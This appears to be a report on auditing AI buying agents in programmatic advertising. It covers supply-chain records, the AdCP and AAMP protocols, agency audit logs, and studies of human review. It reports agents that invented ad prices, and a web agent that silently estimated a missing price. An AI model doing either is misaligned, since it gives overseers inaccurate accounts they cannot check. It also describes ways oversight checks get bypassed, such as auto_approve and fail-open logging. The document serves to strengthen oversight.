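second quarter:  19.97 / 26.97  =  74%
third quarter:   20.37 / 32.26  =  63%
```

An impression that nobody can measure fails the criteria, even if a person watched the whole advertisement. The unmeasured part of spending on connected television grew from 16.9% to 24% over the same quarter, so missing measurements may account for much of the increase in TrueCPM. A planning agent that received only the two TrueCPM figures could mistake missing data for poor performance, as with the retailer's late sales feed, and recommend moving money out of television. The agent would need the unmeasured share as well as the price.

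The quality criteria can also favour the wrong sites. TAG (2026), the certification body behind TAG TrustNet, analysed "AI slop", which it defines as low-value content that AI mass-produces to earn advertising money. AI slop had less invalid traffic than clean sites (0.05% against 0.32%) and higher viewability (77.2% against 74.9%). An agent told to optimise for those two measures would tend to buy more of it. TAG put AI slop at 1.3% to 2.4% of spending on the open web, but the share for individual advertisers ranged from 0.11% to 13.84%.

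### Advice that reversed in two quarters

The ANA divides its advertisers into a better and a worse half by the share of their spending that meets the criteria. The second-quarter figures in the table come from Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026).

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying spending, better half | 54.0% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Qualifying spending, worse half | 32.1% | 31.1% | 29.6% |
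| Price per thousand, better half | $5.45 | $7.90 | $9.12 |
| Price per thousand, worse half | $7.40 | $6.55 | $6.75 |
| Sites and apps, better half | 32,998 | About 19,000 fewer than the worse half | 63,420 |
| Sites and apps, worse half | 67,049 | | 37,653 |

In the first quarter, the better half of advertisers paid lower prices and bought from about half as many sites as the other half. The ANA concluded that improving quality reduces cost and presented buying from fewer sites as a deliberate choice that produces better results. By the third quarter, the better half was paying more and buying from far more sites.

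Sorting advertisers by their results and then comparing their habits cannot show which habits caused the results. The advertisers in each half can also change from quarter to quarter, especially while the number of participants is growing. If a planning agent had cited the first-quarter report to support "buy from fewer sites", the source would have been real, but its data did not establish the claim.

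### Three records of who sold an impression

Log matching happens after the sale, but three standards from the IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical standards body, give a buyer some information about the sellers beforehand.

- *ads.txt* is a file on the publisher's website that lists the accounts allowed to sell its advertising space.
- *sellers.json* is a file in which a supply-side platform identifies the companies behind its seller accounts and marks each one as a publisher, an intermediary or both.
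- The *SupplyChain object* travels with each bid request, the message that offers an impression for sale, and lists the companies that will handle the payment.

Each node in the list names an advertising system and the seller's account in that system. The nodes run from the original source to the final seller, according to The MediaGrid's *Source Object* documentation. PPC Land's *SupplyChain object* explains that a flag called `complete` is 1 if the chain is declared to run all the way back to the owner of the site or app, and 0 if not.

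A buyer can look up every account in *sellers.json* and check the publisher's *ads.txt* for permission to sell. These checks show whether the records agree with each other, but not whether they accurately describe what happened to the money.

### A chain with an undeclared reseller

Suppose a running magazine lets a reseller sell its advertising space. The reseller opens account 88 on a supply-side platform in the magazine's name, and the platform accepts the magazine as the account holder. The reseller then offers the space through that account, where the shoe retailer's buyer agent finds it.

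| | What happened | What the buyer agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| First node | The reseller's system, with the magazine's account | Missing |
| Final node | The platform, with account 88 | The platform, with account 88 |
| `complete` | 1 would be correct only with both nodes | 1 |

The buyer agent runs its checks. The magazine's *ads.txt* lists account 88 as permitted, because the magazine agreed to let the reseller use it. The platform's *sellers.json* names the magazine as the account's owner, because that is what the reseller told the platform. The flag is 1. All three results agree, so the agent concludes that it is buying from the magazine through one platform.

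The reviewer could detect the reselling by comparing payments. If the platform receives $10 per thousand impressions and keeps $1, it pays $9 to account 88. The reseller keeps $3 and passes $6 to the magazine. From the buyer agent's record, the reviewer would infer that the magazine received $9, and would need the magazine's own revenue figures to find the missing $3. PwC attempted this kind of comparison, and undeclared reselling is one possible explanation for part of its unknown delta.

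The platform could not have added the reseller's node itself. According to Prebid's *Supply Chain Object Module*, the standard forbids supply-side platforms from adding intermediaries that come before them, so those intermediaries have to declare themselves. Google's *Bid transparency with the SupplyChain object* gives a similar example. When one company manages another publisher's advertising space through Google, Google needs that company to share the publisher's seller ID before it can build a complete chain.

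A false flag can also survive further sales. Indicue's *Supply Chain (sChain) Handling* describes a platform that leaves an incoming 1 or 0 unchanged when it appends its own node, and sets the flag to 0 if it received no chain. The platform therefore passes on a false 1 as well as a correct 0, which warns that something is missing.

The flag is therefore useful mainly when it is 0, because the buyer then knows there is a gap. A 1 is a declared link. If the platform had correctly marked account 88 as an intermediary's, the buyer agent could have caught the contradiction, because a complete chain should begin with an account that belongs to the publisher. HUMAN Security's *SupplyChain Object* describes a commercial service that checks chains against the other two standards, which could find this mismatch. The service would find no mismatch in the version where every file contains the reseller's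 false statement.

Companies can also affect a bid request without handling payment. Kevel's *SupplyChain (schain) object* notes that version 1.0 includes only companies in the flow of payment. TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Releases SupplyChain v1.1* reports that a proposed update would add nodes for companies that take technical control of a request, such as those that insert advertisements into video streams, and mark them as unpaid. The IAB Tech Lab took public comments until 21 August 2026. The update would give a reviewer more companies to ask for logs, but each company would still have to declare its part truthfully.

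### What an audience segment is based on

Even a perfect supply chain record shows only where an advertisement ran. The retailer may also have paid extra to reach an audience segment called "running enthusiasts". A data company might build that segment by starting with people who visited running websites, linking those visits to phones and televisions, and then using a model to add people who behave similarly. The buyer agent typically receives the segment's name, size and price.

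The IAB Tech Lab has a standard label for audience data, on which the seller states where the data came from, how it built the segment and how often it updates the segment. A label could show that most members of a "running enthusiasts" segment were added by a model and never visited a running site. Because the seller fills in the label, its claims are unverified until someone tests the segment itself.

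The retailer could run such a test with its own customers, if their consent and the law allow it. Suppose it can match 1,000 customers to the data company's list and knows from its sales that 400 of them bought running shoes. The segment contains 200 of the 1,000, and 90 of those 200 did. The segment is therefore right 45% of the time, compared with 40% for customers picked at random. The retailer should compare the price of the segment with that gain of five percentage points. A shoe shop's customers are not typical of the public, so the same segment could do better or worse elsewhere.

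The ANA's criteria would not reveal a poor audience segment. An ad meant for runners can be viewable, free of fraud and on a respectable site, yet reach someone who never runs. In the first quarter of 2026, the worse half of the ANA's advertisers spent 5.0% of their money on data from demand-side platforms and the better half spent 3.4%, but that difference alone does not show that the data were bad.

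### Closed platforms

Much online advertising runs on platforms, known in the industry as walled gardens, that control the ad space, the auction and the measurement. *‘Unknown delta’ discovered as programmatic supply chain transparency improves* (Hickman, 2023) reports that the second British study identified these platforms as a barrier to progress.

In Google's Performance Max and Meta's Advantage+, the advertiser supplies a budget, a goal and material for the advertisements. The platform's software then decides much of what a media planner would otherwise choose, including where the advertisements appear and who sees them. If a retailer's planning agent recommends putting $20,000 into such a campaign because the platform reports a cost of $28 per sale, the retailer can record that report as an input. But it cannot reconstruct the platform's choices from its own trace, because the platform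 made them on its own computers.

Buyers want more of this information. In IAB's *Business Outcomes Are Just the Beginning* (2026), a US survey about digital video advertising, 36% of buyers asked for an audit trail for AI agents. The IAB also found that buyers were unsure where their advertisements run and where the ad space comes from.

The retailer can still test the platform's claim about sales without access to its internal data. It could choose half of its sales regions at random, stop the campaign there for four weeks and compare sales in its own accounts. If regions with the campaign averaged 1,050 sales and the others 1,000, the campaign added about 50 sales per region, provided there were enough regions to rule out chance. Dividing the campaign's cost per region by 50 gives a cost per additional sale to compare with the reported $28. Like a replay, this test measures the effect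 of removing one thing, in this case the whole campaign, so the retailer would still not know which placements produced the sales or why the platform chose them.

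## AdCP and AAMP: records kept when agents buy advertising from agents

When a retailer's buyer agent deals with a publisher's seller agent instead of a closed platform, the agents exchange messages about products, prices and orders, and both companies can keep the messages. The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) and the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP) are competing sets of rules for these exchanges. Both also include spending checks and a log of the results.

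### One purchase through AdCP

AdCP launched in October 2025 with six founding members, including Scope3, Yahoo and PubMatic, according to PPC Land's *Prebid stewards open source sales agent publishers needed for AI buying*. The trade association AgenticAdvertising.Org now runs it and gives brands, agencies, publishers and technology providers equal voting weight. Agents send AdCP's messages over MCP or Agent2Agent.

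Suppose the shoe retailer accepts the recommendation to move $20,000 from video to search, and a shopping site sells places in its search results through a seller agent. AdCP divides the purchase into three main tasks:

1. With `get_products`, the buyer agent asks what is for sale, and the seller agent replies with its products.
2. With `create_media_buy`, the buyer agent orders $20,000 of one product.
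3. With `get_media_buy_delivery`, the buyer agent asks what has run so far.

Both companies can now show what the retailer ordered and what the seller reported delivering. The delivery report is the seller's own count, so checking it requires an independent log of impressions. None of the three tasks requires an explanation of why the retailer wanted more search advertising, because the retailer's agents decided that before the first request.

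### The plan and the checks against it

AdCP's campaign governance adds a governance agent, which holds the buyer's limits and checks purchases against them. Suppose next week's budget matches last week's, with $60,000 for video and $64,000 for search. The retailer first registers a plan with `sync_plans`. The plan contains the authorised total of $124,000, the share for each channel, the policies that apply and whether a person must review every action. Each change gives the plan a new version number, and a check applies to one version.

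The next task, `check_governance`, compares an action with the plan. The buyer agent calls it before approaching sellers, and the seller has to call it again before carrying out the order. The seller uses its own credentials, so a buyer agent can't avoid the check by not calling the task. If the buyer agent asked about $20,000 and then ordered $25,000, the seller's check would contain the larger amount. The independence of these checks still depends on who runs the governance agent, because an outside agency that ran both it and the buyer agent would be checking its own work.

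According to AdCP, the remaining budget goes down only when someone reports the result with `report_plan_outcome`, not when a purchase is approved. If $20,000 remains and two agents each ask to spend all of it, both could get approval before either reports a purchase, unless the governance agent sets money aside in the meantime. The report is also the sender's own statement, so its accuracy depends on the sender.

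`get_plan_audit_logs` returns the plan's budget and history. It gives only a summary unless the caller asks for every entry, so a retailer that saved just the default reply would not have the individual checks.

### What the seller can see

A seller could bargain harder if it knew the retailer's total budget. AdCP therefore keeps the plan's totals with the buyer and gives the seller only a token called `governance_context` and access to the entries for its own transactions. A request for a plan that does not exist returns the same error as a request for someone else's plan, so outsiders cannot discover which plans exist by guessing names.

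The buyer can give the seller proof of a check in four fields: the token, the decision, the policies the agent evaluated and a hash of the plan.

```
plan_hash = base64url(SHA-256(JCS(plan)))
```

JCS writes the plan in one fixed form, so field order and extra spaces don't affect the hash. SHA-256 computes the hash from that form, and base64url encodes it as plain text.

The hash spares the seller from trusting the buyer's summary, as AdCP's documentation argues, but only once the seller has the plan, because a hash doesn't reveal the budget. If the retailer discloses the plan in a dispute, the seller can hash it and confirm that it is the version behind the approval. The seller must still trust that the governance agent applied the plan correctly.

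The token is more useful at the time of sale. In version 3.0, governance agents must sign it, but sellers may choose whether to verify the signature. From version 3.1, every seller must verify the signature and confirm that the token is meant for that seller, has not expired, and has not been reused or revoked. A valid token shows only that the governance agent approved the purchase.

These tasks were still unsettled in mid-2026. AdCP's June documentation marks campaign governance as experimental in 3.0 and allows changes between 3.x versions with six weeks' notice. It lists only "approved", "denied" and "conditions" as decisions, while AdCP's Python library also includes "escalated", for actions halted until a person reviews them. Anyone reading an old log therefore needs to know which version was in use when it was recorded.

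### Facts and judgements in a governance finding

When the governance agent denies a purchase or attaches conditions, it explains why in one or more findings. It can also add findings to an approval, for example to warn that the budget is nearly used up. AdCP's *Interface CheckGovernanceResponse* defines the fields.

| Field | What it holds | Recorded fact | Agent's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | The type of check, such as budget or brand safety | Which check raised the issue | Whether the issue belongs there |
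| Policy (optional) | The identifier of a rule | Which rule the agent named | Whether the rule covers this purchase |
| Severity | How serious the issue is | The level the agent chose | Whether that level is right |
| Explanation | A description of the issue | The wording | Whether the description is true |
| Confidence (optional) | A number from 0 to 1 | The number | How likely the violation is |
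| Reason for uncertainty (optional) | Why confidence is below 1 | The wording | Whether that is the real source of doubt |

The log can prove that the agent wrote all six entries, but only some of them are easy to verify. Anyone can check a finding that an order for $130,000 exceeds a limit of $124,000. To check a finding that an advertisement might appeal to children, the reviewer has to look at the advertisement and judge it again. The log uses the same fields for both kinds of finding, whether a simple program or a language model wrote them.

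In AdCP's example, a definite violation has a confidence score of 0.95, and one that depends on who turns out to be in an audience segment has a score of 0.6. For 0.6 to work as a probability, about 60 of every 100 findings with that score should turn out to be violations, and the retailer would have to review a sample to check this. Each governance agent also sets its own threshold for giving a reason for uncertainty, so a missing reason does not mean that confidence was high.

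The rest of the reply is mostly factual and includes an identifier for the check, the plan, the decision, the policies evaluated and the time an approval expires. It also includes the mode, which affects what a denial means. In enforce mode, "denied" means that the governance agent blocked the purchase. In advisory mode, the purchase may have gone ahead anyway. A reviewer who counts denials without reading the mode could overstate how many purchases the retailer prevented.

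### The three parts of AAMP

IAB Tech Lab, which also publishes *ads.txt* and *sellers.json*, named its agentic advertising programme AAMP in February 2026. PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab names its agentic ad initiative AAMP* (2026) reports that people had been mistaking two of the programme's components for the whole. AAMP has three parts.

- Agentic Foundations covers execution. It includes the Agentic Real-Time Framework, which runs agents' services inside a platform's own systems so that they can respond within the short time an auction allows.
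- Agentic Protocols covers how agents find each other, negotiate and place orders. IAB Tech Lab supplies working code for a buyer agent and a seller agent.
- The Agent Registry lists agents so that companies can check whom they are dealing with. It had ten active entries in March.

The seller agent gives each buyer agent one of five trust levels, from "blocked" and "unknown" to "preferred". It can check the registry before deciding, which helps it turn away impostors.

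AAMP's buyer agent starts at an earlier stage than an AdCP purchase. It receives a campaign brief and splits the budget between channels, according to IAB Tech Lab's *Ad Buyer Agent*. Specialist agents for each channel then search sellers' catalogues and make recommendations, which a person can review before the software books anything. Agents below the specialists handle narrower jobs, such as choosing audiences. IAB Tech Lab's *Agent Hierarchy* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their default model, with memory switched on, so replaying a run would require the contents of that memory.

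### What the AAMP buyer agent writes down

The buyer agent logs 13 types of event, including price requests, negotiation rounds, budget allocations and bookings. In an example from IAB Tech Lab's *Event Bus*, the buyer offers $12 per thousand impressions in the second round, the seller asks for $15, and they settle on $14. All events in a run share an identifier, so a reviewer can put the negotiation back in order.

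None of the 13 event types covers incoming sales or performance data, or a person's approval. The example of a budget allocation lists the channels and the total, but not the amount for each channel or a reason for the allocation. Developers can add such details because each event accepts extra data.

The log can also miss events. IAB Tech Lab designed it to "fail open": a deal continues even if the software cannot record it, so a missing entry does not prove that nothing happened. By default, the program keeps events only in memory and loses them when it stops. A separate function saves them to a database, but the buyer agent's web interface reads only the copy in memory. A reviewer who used that interface after a restart could find an empty log while the database still held the whole negotiation.

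This description of the log dates from June 2026, before version 2.3 of AAMP appeared in July.

### "Deterministic and provable"

IAB Tech Lab claims that in version 2.3, any path that commits spending is "deterministic and provable". The Desk (2026) adds that a person must approve spending outside set value thresholds. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so a reviewer could rerun it and confirm the result. Language models often don't, so the claim would be strong if it covered every decision behind a purchase.

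IAB Tech Lab's documentation from the months before the release describes a mixture of fixed rules and models. The seller agent's pricing engine calculates discounts using fixed rules, without a language model. IAB Tech Lab's *Architecture Overview* also describes AI agents that decide whether to accept, reject or counter a buyer's proposal. Messages sent over Agent2Agent, which the buyer agent uses for complex negotiations, pass through a language-processing step before they reach the seller's tools.

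The documentation is less consistent about human approval. IAB Tech Lab's *Buyer Guide Overview* describes an enforced approval step before any spending, while *Ad Buyer Agent* calls the step optional. The code examples show that the difference comes from a setting called `auto_approve`. It is off by default, according to IAB Tech Lab's *Bookings API*, so bookings normally wait for a person. When it is on, the software in IAB Tech Lab's *Booking Flow* approves every recommendation and books the deals. Since the log had no event for approvals, it would not show whether a manager or the setting had approved the $20,000.

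In April, IAB Tech Lab's *Approval & Human-in-the-Loop* listed approval rules based on deal value among future features for sellers, such as automatic approval below $10,000. Sellers could already require a person to decide on every proposal, and the record of that decision included who made it and why.

Version 2.3 may have changed all of this. The earlier documentation neither supports nor refutes the claim, so the evidence is IAB Tech Lab's own announcement. The nearly 5,000 unit tests IAB Tech Lab reports for the agents support it only indirectly, because a unit test checks one small piece of code on inputs a developer chose.

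The most plausible reading is that language models help decide what to book and fixed code then makes the final booking. If so, the retailer could prove that the software booked exactly the $20,000 the manager approved, but it could not find out why an agent had proposed search by rerunning the booking code.

Whether spending reaches a threshold also depends on how the software counts it. With a limit of $10,000 per deal, the $20,000 transfer would go to the manager, but four purchases of $5,000 each would not. A limit on the total for a day or a campaign would catch them.

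### A source for every price, and a list of approved sellers

Before version 2.3 of AAMP, the buyer and seller agents sometimes made up a price per thousand impressions when the real one was missing from a negotiation. PPC Land's *AAMP 2.3 blocks AI agents from inventing ad prices* reports that a new field records the source of each price at every step, so a company can forbid prices without one.

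A reviewer could not have found the problem by reading the negotiation, because an invented price of $14 looks the same as a real one. The new field shows whether a quote supports the price, but not whether the quote was a good one.

The other change lets the buyer agent check sellers against a list of companies that the retailer has approved. The list is on the IAB Diligence Platform, a compliance service. The buyer agent checks it when it searches for products and again before it creates a deal. IAB Tech Lab's *IAB Diligence Platform* gives the details, and several of them affect what a reviewer can conclude:

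- The check is off by default. If the retailer turns on enforcement but forgets to enter its access key, the software skips the check and only logs a warning.
- With enforcement on and a key in place, a failed connection stops the deal. This is the opposite of the event log, where a failure lets the deal continue.
- The agent keeps each answer for 15 minutes by default, so the second check can reuse the first one's answer. If the retailer withdraws its approval in between, the deal can still go through.

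### Why there are two protocols

According to Digiday's *AdCP vs. IAB Tech Lab*, AdCP's supporters want new standards designed for agents, while IAB Tech Lab wants to adapt the standards that advertising companies already use.

AdCP is meant to let an agent find advertising space, compare prices and start campaigns on many platforms through one interface, without custom work for each. It specifies what a platform has to do but not how. AAMP builds on OpenRTB, the standard for auction messages, and OpenDirect, the standard for direct purchases. Companies that use these standards can keep their existing audience and targeting tools, but developers have to understand OpenRTB's terminology before they can connect to AAMP.

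For a while, the industry usually described the two protocols as complementary, with AdCP for planning campaigns and AAMP for individual impressions. Shailley Singh, IAB Tech Lab's chief operating officer, published a rebuttal in August 2026. According to *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says* (Rijo, 2026), Singh listed 13 business functions that both protocols cover and argued that AAMP also handles planning, negotiation, orders and direct sales without an auction. He accepted that neither could fully replace the other, but said that large parts were interchangeable.

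AAMP's buyer agent takes a brief, divides a budget and books deals, which supports Singh's claim that the protocols overlap. But Singh is defending his own organisation's product, and the overlap does not show which protocol performs these functions better.

Some comparisons had claimed that a single AdCP order leads to thousands of AAMP impression events. Singh objected that no agreed rule connects the two. A retailer that ordered through AdCP and received impressions through AAMP would therefore have to match the order with the impression logs by its own method. PwC's study for ISBA showed how often such matching fails.

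| | AdCP | AAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | New tasks designed for agents | Existing advertising standards |
| Check before spending | The governance agent compares the purchase with a plan | Approval step, price sources and optional list of approved sellers |
| Main record | History of each plan, with findings | Events in the buyer's and the seller's own logs |
| What the other side can check | Signed token and hash of the plan | The other agent's entry in the registry |
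| Main uncertainty in mid-2026 | Governance still experimental | Claim about deterministic spending rests on an announcement |

### How much advertising agents buy this way

Jochen Schlosser, the technology chief of the advertising company Adform, said in September 2026 that very little money passes through either protocol. *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale* (Rijo, 2026) reports his view that both are past the earliest stage and have almost the same purposes. Schlosser has a reason to play down the difference between them, because Adform sells software to both buyers and sellers and would have to pay to support two protocols.

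The other figures are also small. Magnite, which runs a supply-side platform, completed its first test in December 2025 with Scope3's buyer agent. PubMatic had live campaigns by early January. EMARKETER's *PubMatic and Optable turn agentic ad buying into live campaigns* reports roughly 30 campaigns at PubMatic, about half of which used a direct connection between PubMatic's agent and one from Optable. This figure does not measure the use of AdCP or AAMP across the market, because it counts campaigns rather than spending and PubMatic links the agents through its own framework.

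Schlosser expects advertising platforms to translate between the protocols so that advertisers don't have to choose one. That would save work, since he estimates that a custom connection for deals takes 250 to 350 days of labour, compared with 50 on a shared standard. But translation could lose information. If a buyer used AdCP and the seller used AAMP, the platform would have to find a place for the governance token and the source of each price. A field with no equivalent in the other protocol could be dropped, even if both companies had followed their own protocol.

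### The shoe recommendation in both systems

Both systems would let the mistaken transfer through, unless the retailer had added a check of its own.

In AdCP, the budget check approves the transfer because the total stays at $124,000. A governance agent could flag search's rise from 52% to 68% of the total if the plan fixed each channel's share, but only as a departure from the plan. A manager who believed that video costs $50 a sale would probably change the plan and run the check again. The log would then hold a new version of the plan, an approval and a valid hash, all based on the $50 figure.

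In AAMP, the search price comes from a genuine quote by the shopping site, which can be on the retailer's list of approved sellers. A value threshold might require the manager to approve the transfer, but the manager would see $50 for video and $32 for search and have no reason to refuse. The booking code then moves exactly $20,000.

The retailer needs the date through which the video sales are complete, alongside the last day of the costs.

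```
video_costs_through:           Friday
video_sales_complete_through:  Wednesday
```

With both dates, the retailer's rule about matching days would stop the transfer before anyone spent money. In AdCP, the retailer could add this rule to its plan as a custom policy for the governance agent to apply. The agent would also need the dates, but the order it checks normally describes what to buy and leaves out the figures behind the choice. AAMP's budget event can hold both dates as extra data, but the retailer would have to add the comparison to the approval step.

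AAMP already treats a price without a source as unusable, and the retailer could treat a sales count without a completion date the same way. The company that runs the feed would have to supply the date.

### Why the seller made the offer

In one example in IAB Tech Lab's documentation, the buyer agent sees a television package priced at $28.26 per thousand impressions, reduced from $35. The buyer's log can keep both prices and prove that the offer included a 19% discount, but it does not show how the seller arrived at that discount.

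The seller's system holds more information. Its pricing engine sets discounts by the buyer's status, the volume and the type of deal, and another program recommends the lowest acceptable price. According to IAB Tech Lab, the seller's log also records when the system evaluated a proposal and whether it accepted, rejected or countered it. None of this has to reach the buyer. A retailer that received a higher price than a competitor could not tell from its own record whether the cause was a smaller order, a lower trust level or a model's judgement.

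The same applies to the products on offer. If the shopping site's agent puts one search package at the top of its reply to `get_products`, it may have found that package to be the best match for running shoes, or the site may have had trouble selling it. The reply could be identical in both cases. The data behind the choice, such as forecasts of how many people will search for shoes, would stay with the site.

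The seller knows just as little about the retailer. In AdCP it sees only a token and its own transactions, so it cannot tell that the order is based on an incomplete sales file, even if its own figures would have revealed the mistake.

Both sides have commercial reasons for this secrecy, since a seller that reveals its lowest price will have to accept it more often. A contract could give an independent auditor access to both logs without showing either company the other's. The auditor could recompute a discount that came from the pricing engine's rules. If a language model chose the counter-offer, the auditor would find at most the model's stated reasoning, and would have to rerun the decision on the seller's system to test that reasoning.

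## Audit logs at media agencies: whether people can use the record

The people who read such logs day to day work at media agencies, which plan and buy advertising for clients. In September 2026, Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging* described how several agencies track their AI agents.

### The test at Rise

Rise, an agency in the Quad group, has been testing buying agents for a supermarket client since June. It checks them with an audit log built by PubMatic, the supply-side platform. The log lists the agents' actions and helps staff notice when an agent exceeds the limits they set. Harry Tong of PubMatic says the log records every change, with its time, its details and how it was made, such as through the user interface.

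Klaudia Smykowska, a group director at Rise, says she can ask "why did you make that change?" and how the agent got there from the original brief. In her view, Rise can reconstruct both what happened and why, but the log is much better evidence of what happened than of why. Suppose an agent raises its maximum bid from $12 to $14 per thousand impressions at 10:05. The time-stamped change is a recorded link. If the agent later says it raised the bid because the brief asked for more reach, that explanation is a declared link. As in the hint experiments, the explanation may omit what influenced the agent, and Rise could test it only by replaying the decision without that line of the brief.

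For the shoe retailer, a log like this would show that an agent cut the video budget by $20,000 on Saturday. Tong describes a record of changes, which may not include the data the agent read before each change, so the three-day sales file could be missing. A warning about drift would not help either, because the transfer stayed within the authorised total.

PubMatic also earns its money from selling advertising space, so Rise would need its own copy of the log in a dispute over a purchase.

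### What a decision cost

PubMatic's log does not show how many tokens a particular path used. Rise's staff estimate the cost of their tests from what they spend on licences and tokens, how much working time the agents save or use, and how much of the campaign budget pays for actual advertising. George Forge of Rise calls this "a very rough math equation".

A monthly token bill doesn't show which decisions were worth their cost. If an agent uses $60 of tokens to find a $50 saving, the bill includes the $60 but doesn't link it to that decision. OpenTelemetry's spans record the number of tokens in each model call, so Rise could add up the cost of one decision if the spans and the audit log shared an identifier.

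Other agencies limit total use instead. PMG gives each user a daily cap, and Brainlabs reviews staff who exceed their allowance. Dept, where some people used 1.5 million tokens in a day, sends requests through a central gateway that chooses the model. The gateway could send the same request to a different model next time, so anyone replaying it would need the gateway's record of which model answered.

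### A rule and a block

Most of these companies also want a person to approve what an agent proposes. Digiday (2026) reported on Bayer and OMD from a conference in May, and its *‘Humans at the helm, agents in the loop’* covers WPP Media's buyer agent for video.

| Company | Check it described in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bayer | Spending caps, and a rule that people sign off changes an agent recommends |
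| OMD | A person signs off campaign changes, even if agents start to decide them |
| Dept | A named person answers for every piece of work, and decision logs are in development |
| WPP Media | People sign off financial commitments and the launch of campaigns |

These checks have different purposes. Bayer's agents favoured long-standing data partners, for which they had plenty of performance data, and left too little money for testing new ones. According to Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying*, the caps protect those tests. A similar cap on weekly transfers would limit the shoe retailer's loss but wouldn't reveal the mistake. Dept's rule determines who is responsible for an error, but only after someone has noticed it.

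Human approval is not universal, and it may become rarer. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reported in May that PubMatic's chief executive had told investors the company had run more than 30 fully autonomous campaigns. WPP Media expects to change its approval thresholds as tests show where agents decide better than people. It does not plan to publish its findings until early 2027.

A rule that a person must approve every change is weaker than software that blocks each change until someone approves it. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, suggests checking whether the campaign can go live before the person approves it. He also wants the software to require new approval if anyone makes a material change afterward. Similarly, an agent can misread or ignore an instruction to stay within a $124,000 budget, but it cannot exceed a cap that the buying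 platform enforces.

Suppose the retailer has only a rule that the manager must approve budget changes. The planning agent sends her its proposal, but the buyer agent's login already allows it to change budgets, so it could misread a message and move the $20,000 before she answers. With a block, the platform rejects the change until it receives her approval for that amount.

The companies' public accounts mostly describe the approval rule. Brinsa reports that Elizabeth Harden of WPP Media described one agent building campaigns, a second handling governance and a person giving final approval. It is unclear from her description whether the software would stop a launch without that approval. A reviewer can find out by trying to launch a test campaign that nobody has approved. The reviewer should also check the settings, because a setting like `auto_approve` in IAB Tech Lab's buyer agent can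 turn off a block.

### What people approve when software asks them

A block guarantees only that someone pressed the button. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied how well people decide at that point. They gave 80 unpaid volunteers twelve requests each from an agent. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set at the start. In their main example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor an ordinary-looking file built from the raw invoices.

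Each of four groups, with 20 people in each, saw a different screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The restriction and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
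| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Linking the facts may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the evidence is weak, because the plausible range after statistical adjustment ran from about 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they had the log or the links. The late sales feed is a fault of this kind, because it reached the manager through two agents.

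Writing the rules in advance does not seem to remove the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared policies that users wrote with prompts asking them to approve each action. In its first sample of 94 people, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the prompts did, although only 16 people were in the policy group. People who got the prompts still accepted 40% of the overreaching actions shown in them.

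### Mistakes that set off no alarm

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people as they supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent, much as the retailer's manager could open the sales file.

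Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they didn't fix, they rated their confidence that the work met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers to ask for help when they are about to miss something. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but part of that difference may be time spent making the repair.

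Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small, with seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the result suggests that an agency should choose reviewers for their knowledge of how sales data arrive rather than their experience with AI agents.

A full log doesn't help someone who reads only parts of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described spot-checking their agents' work instead of reviewing all of it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use the long traces of a web-browsing agent. One task was to compare annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. In six runs, the agent could not find the child's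 price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed the estimate, and none of those three reached the right answer.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter displays with twelve people. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. But the participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did badly. Several accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, as it did in the shoe retailer's case.

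A final test with twelve other people compared the original trace with a display built around the checklist. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one, not a meaningful difference. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

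### Explanations and links to evidence

An explanation can make a recommendation more convincing without helping anyone judge it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people difficult science and mathematics problems along with an AI's answers. The participants had finished high school but could rarely solve the problems themselves, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people each saw four right answers and four wrong ones. The acceptance rates for wrong answers can be calculated from the published accuracy figures.

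| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

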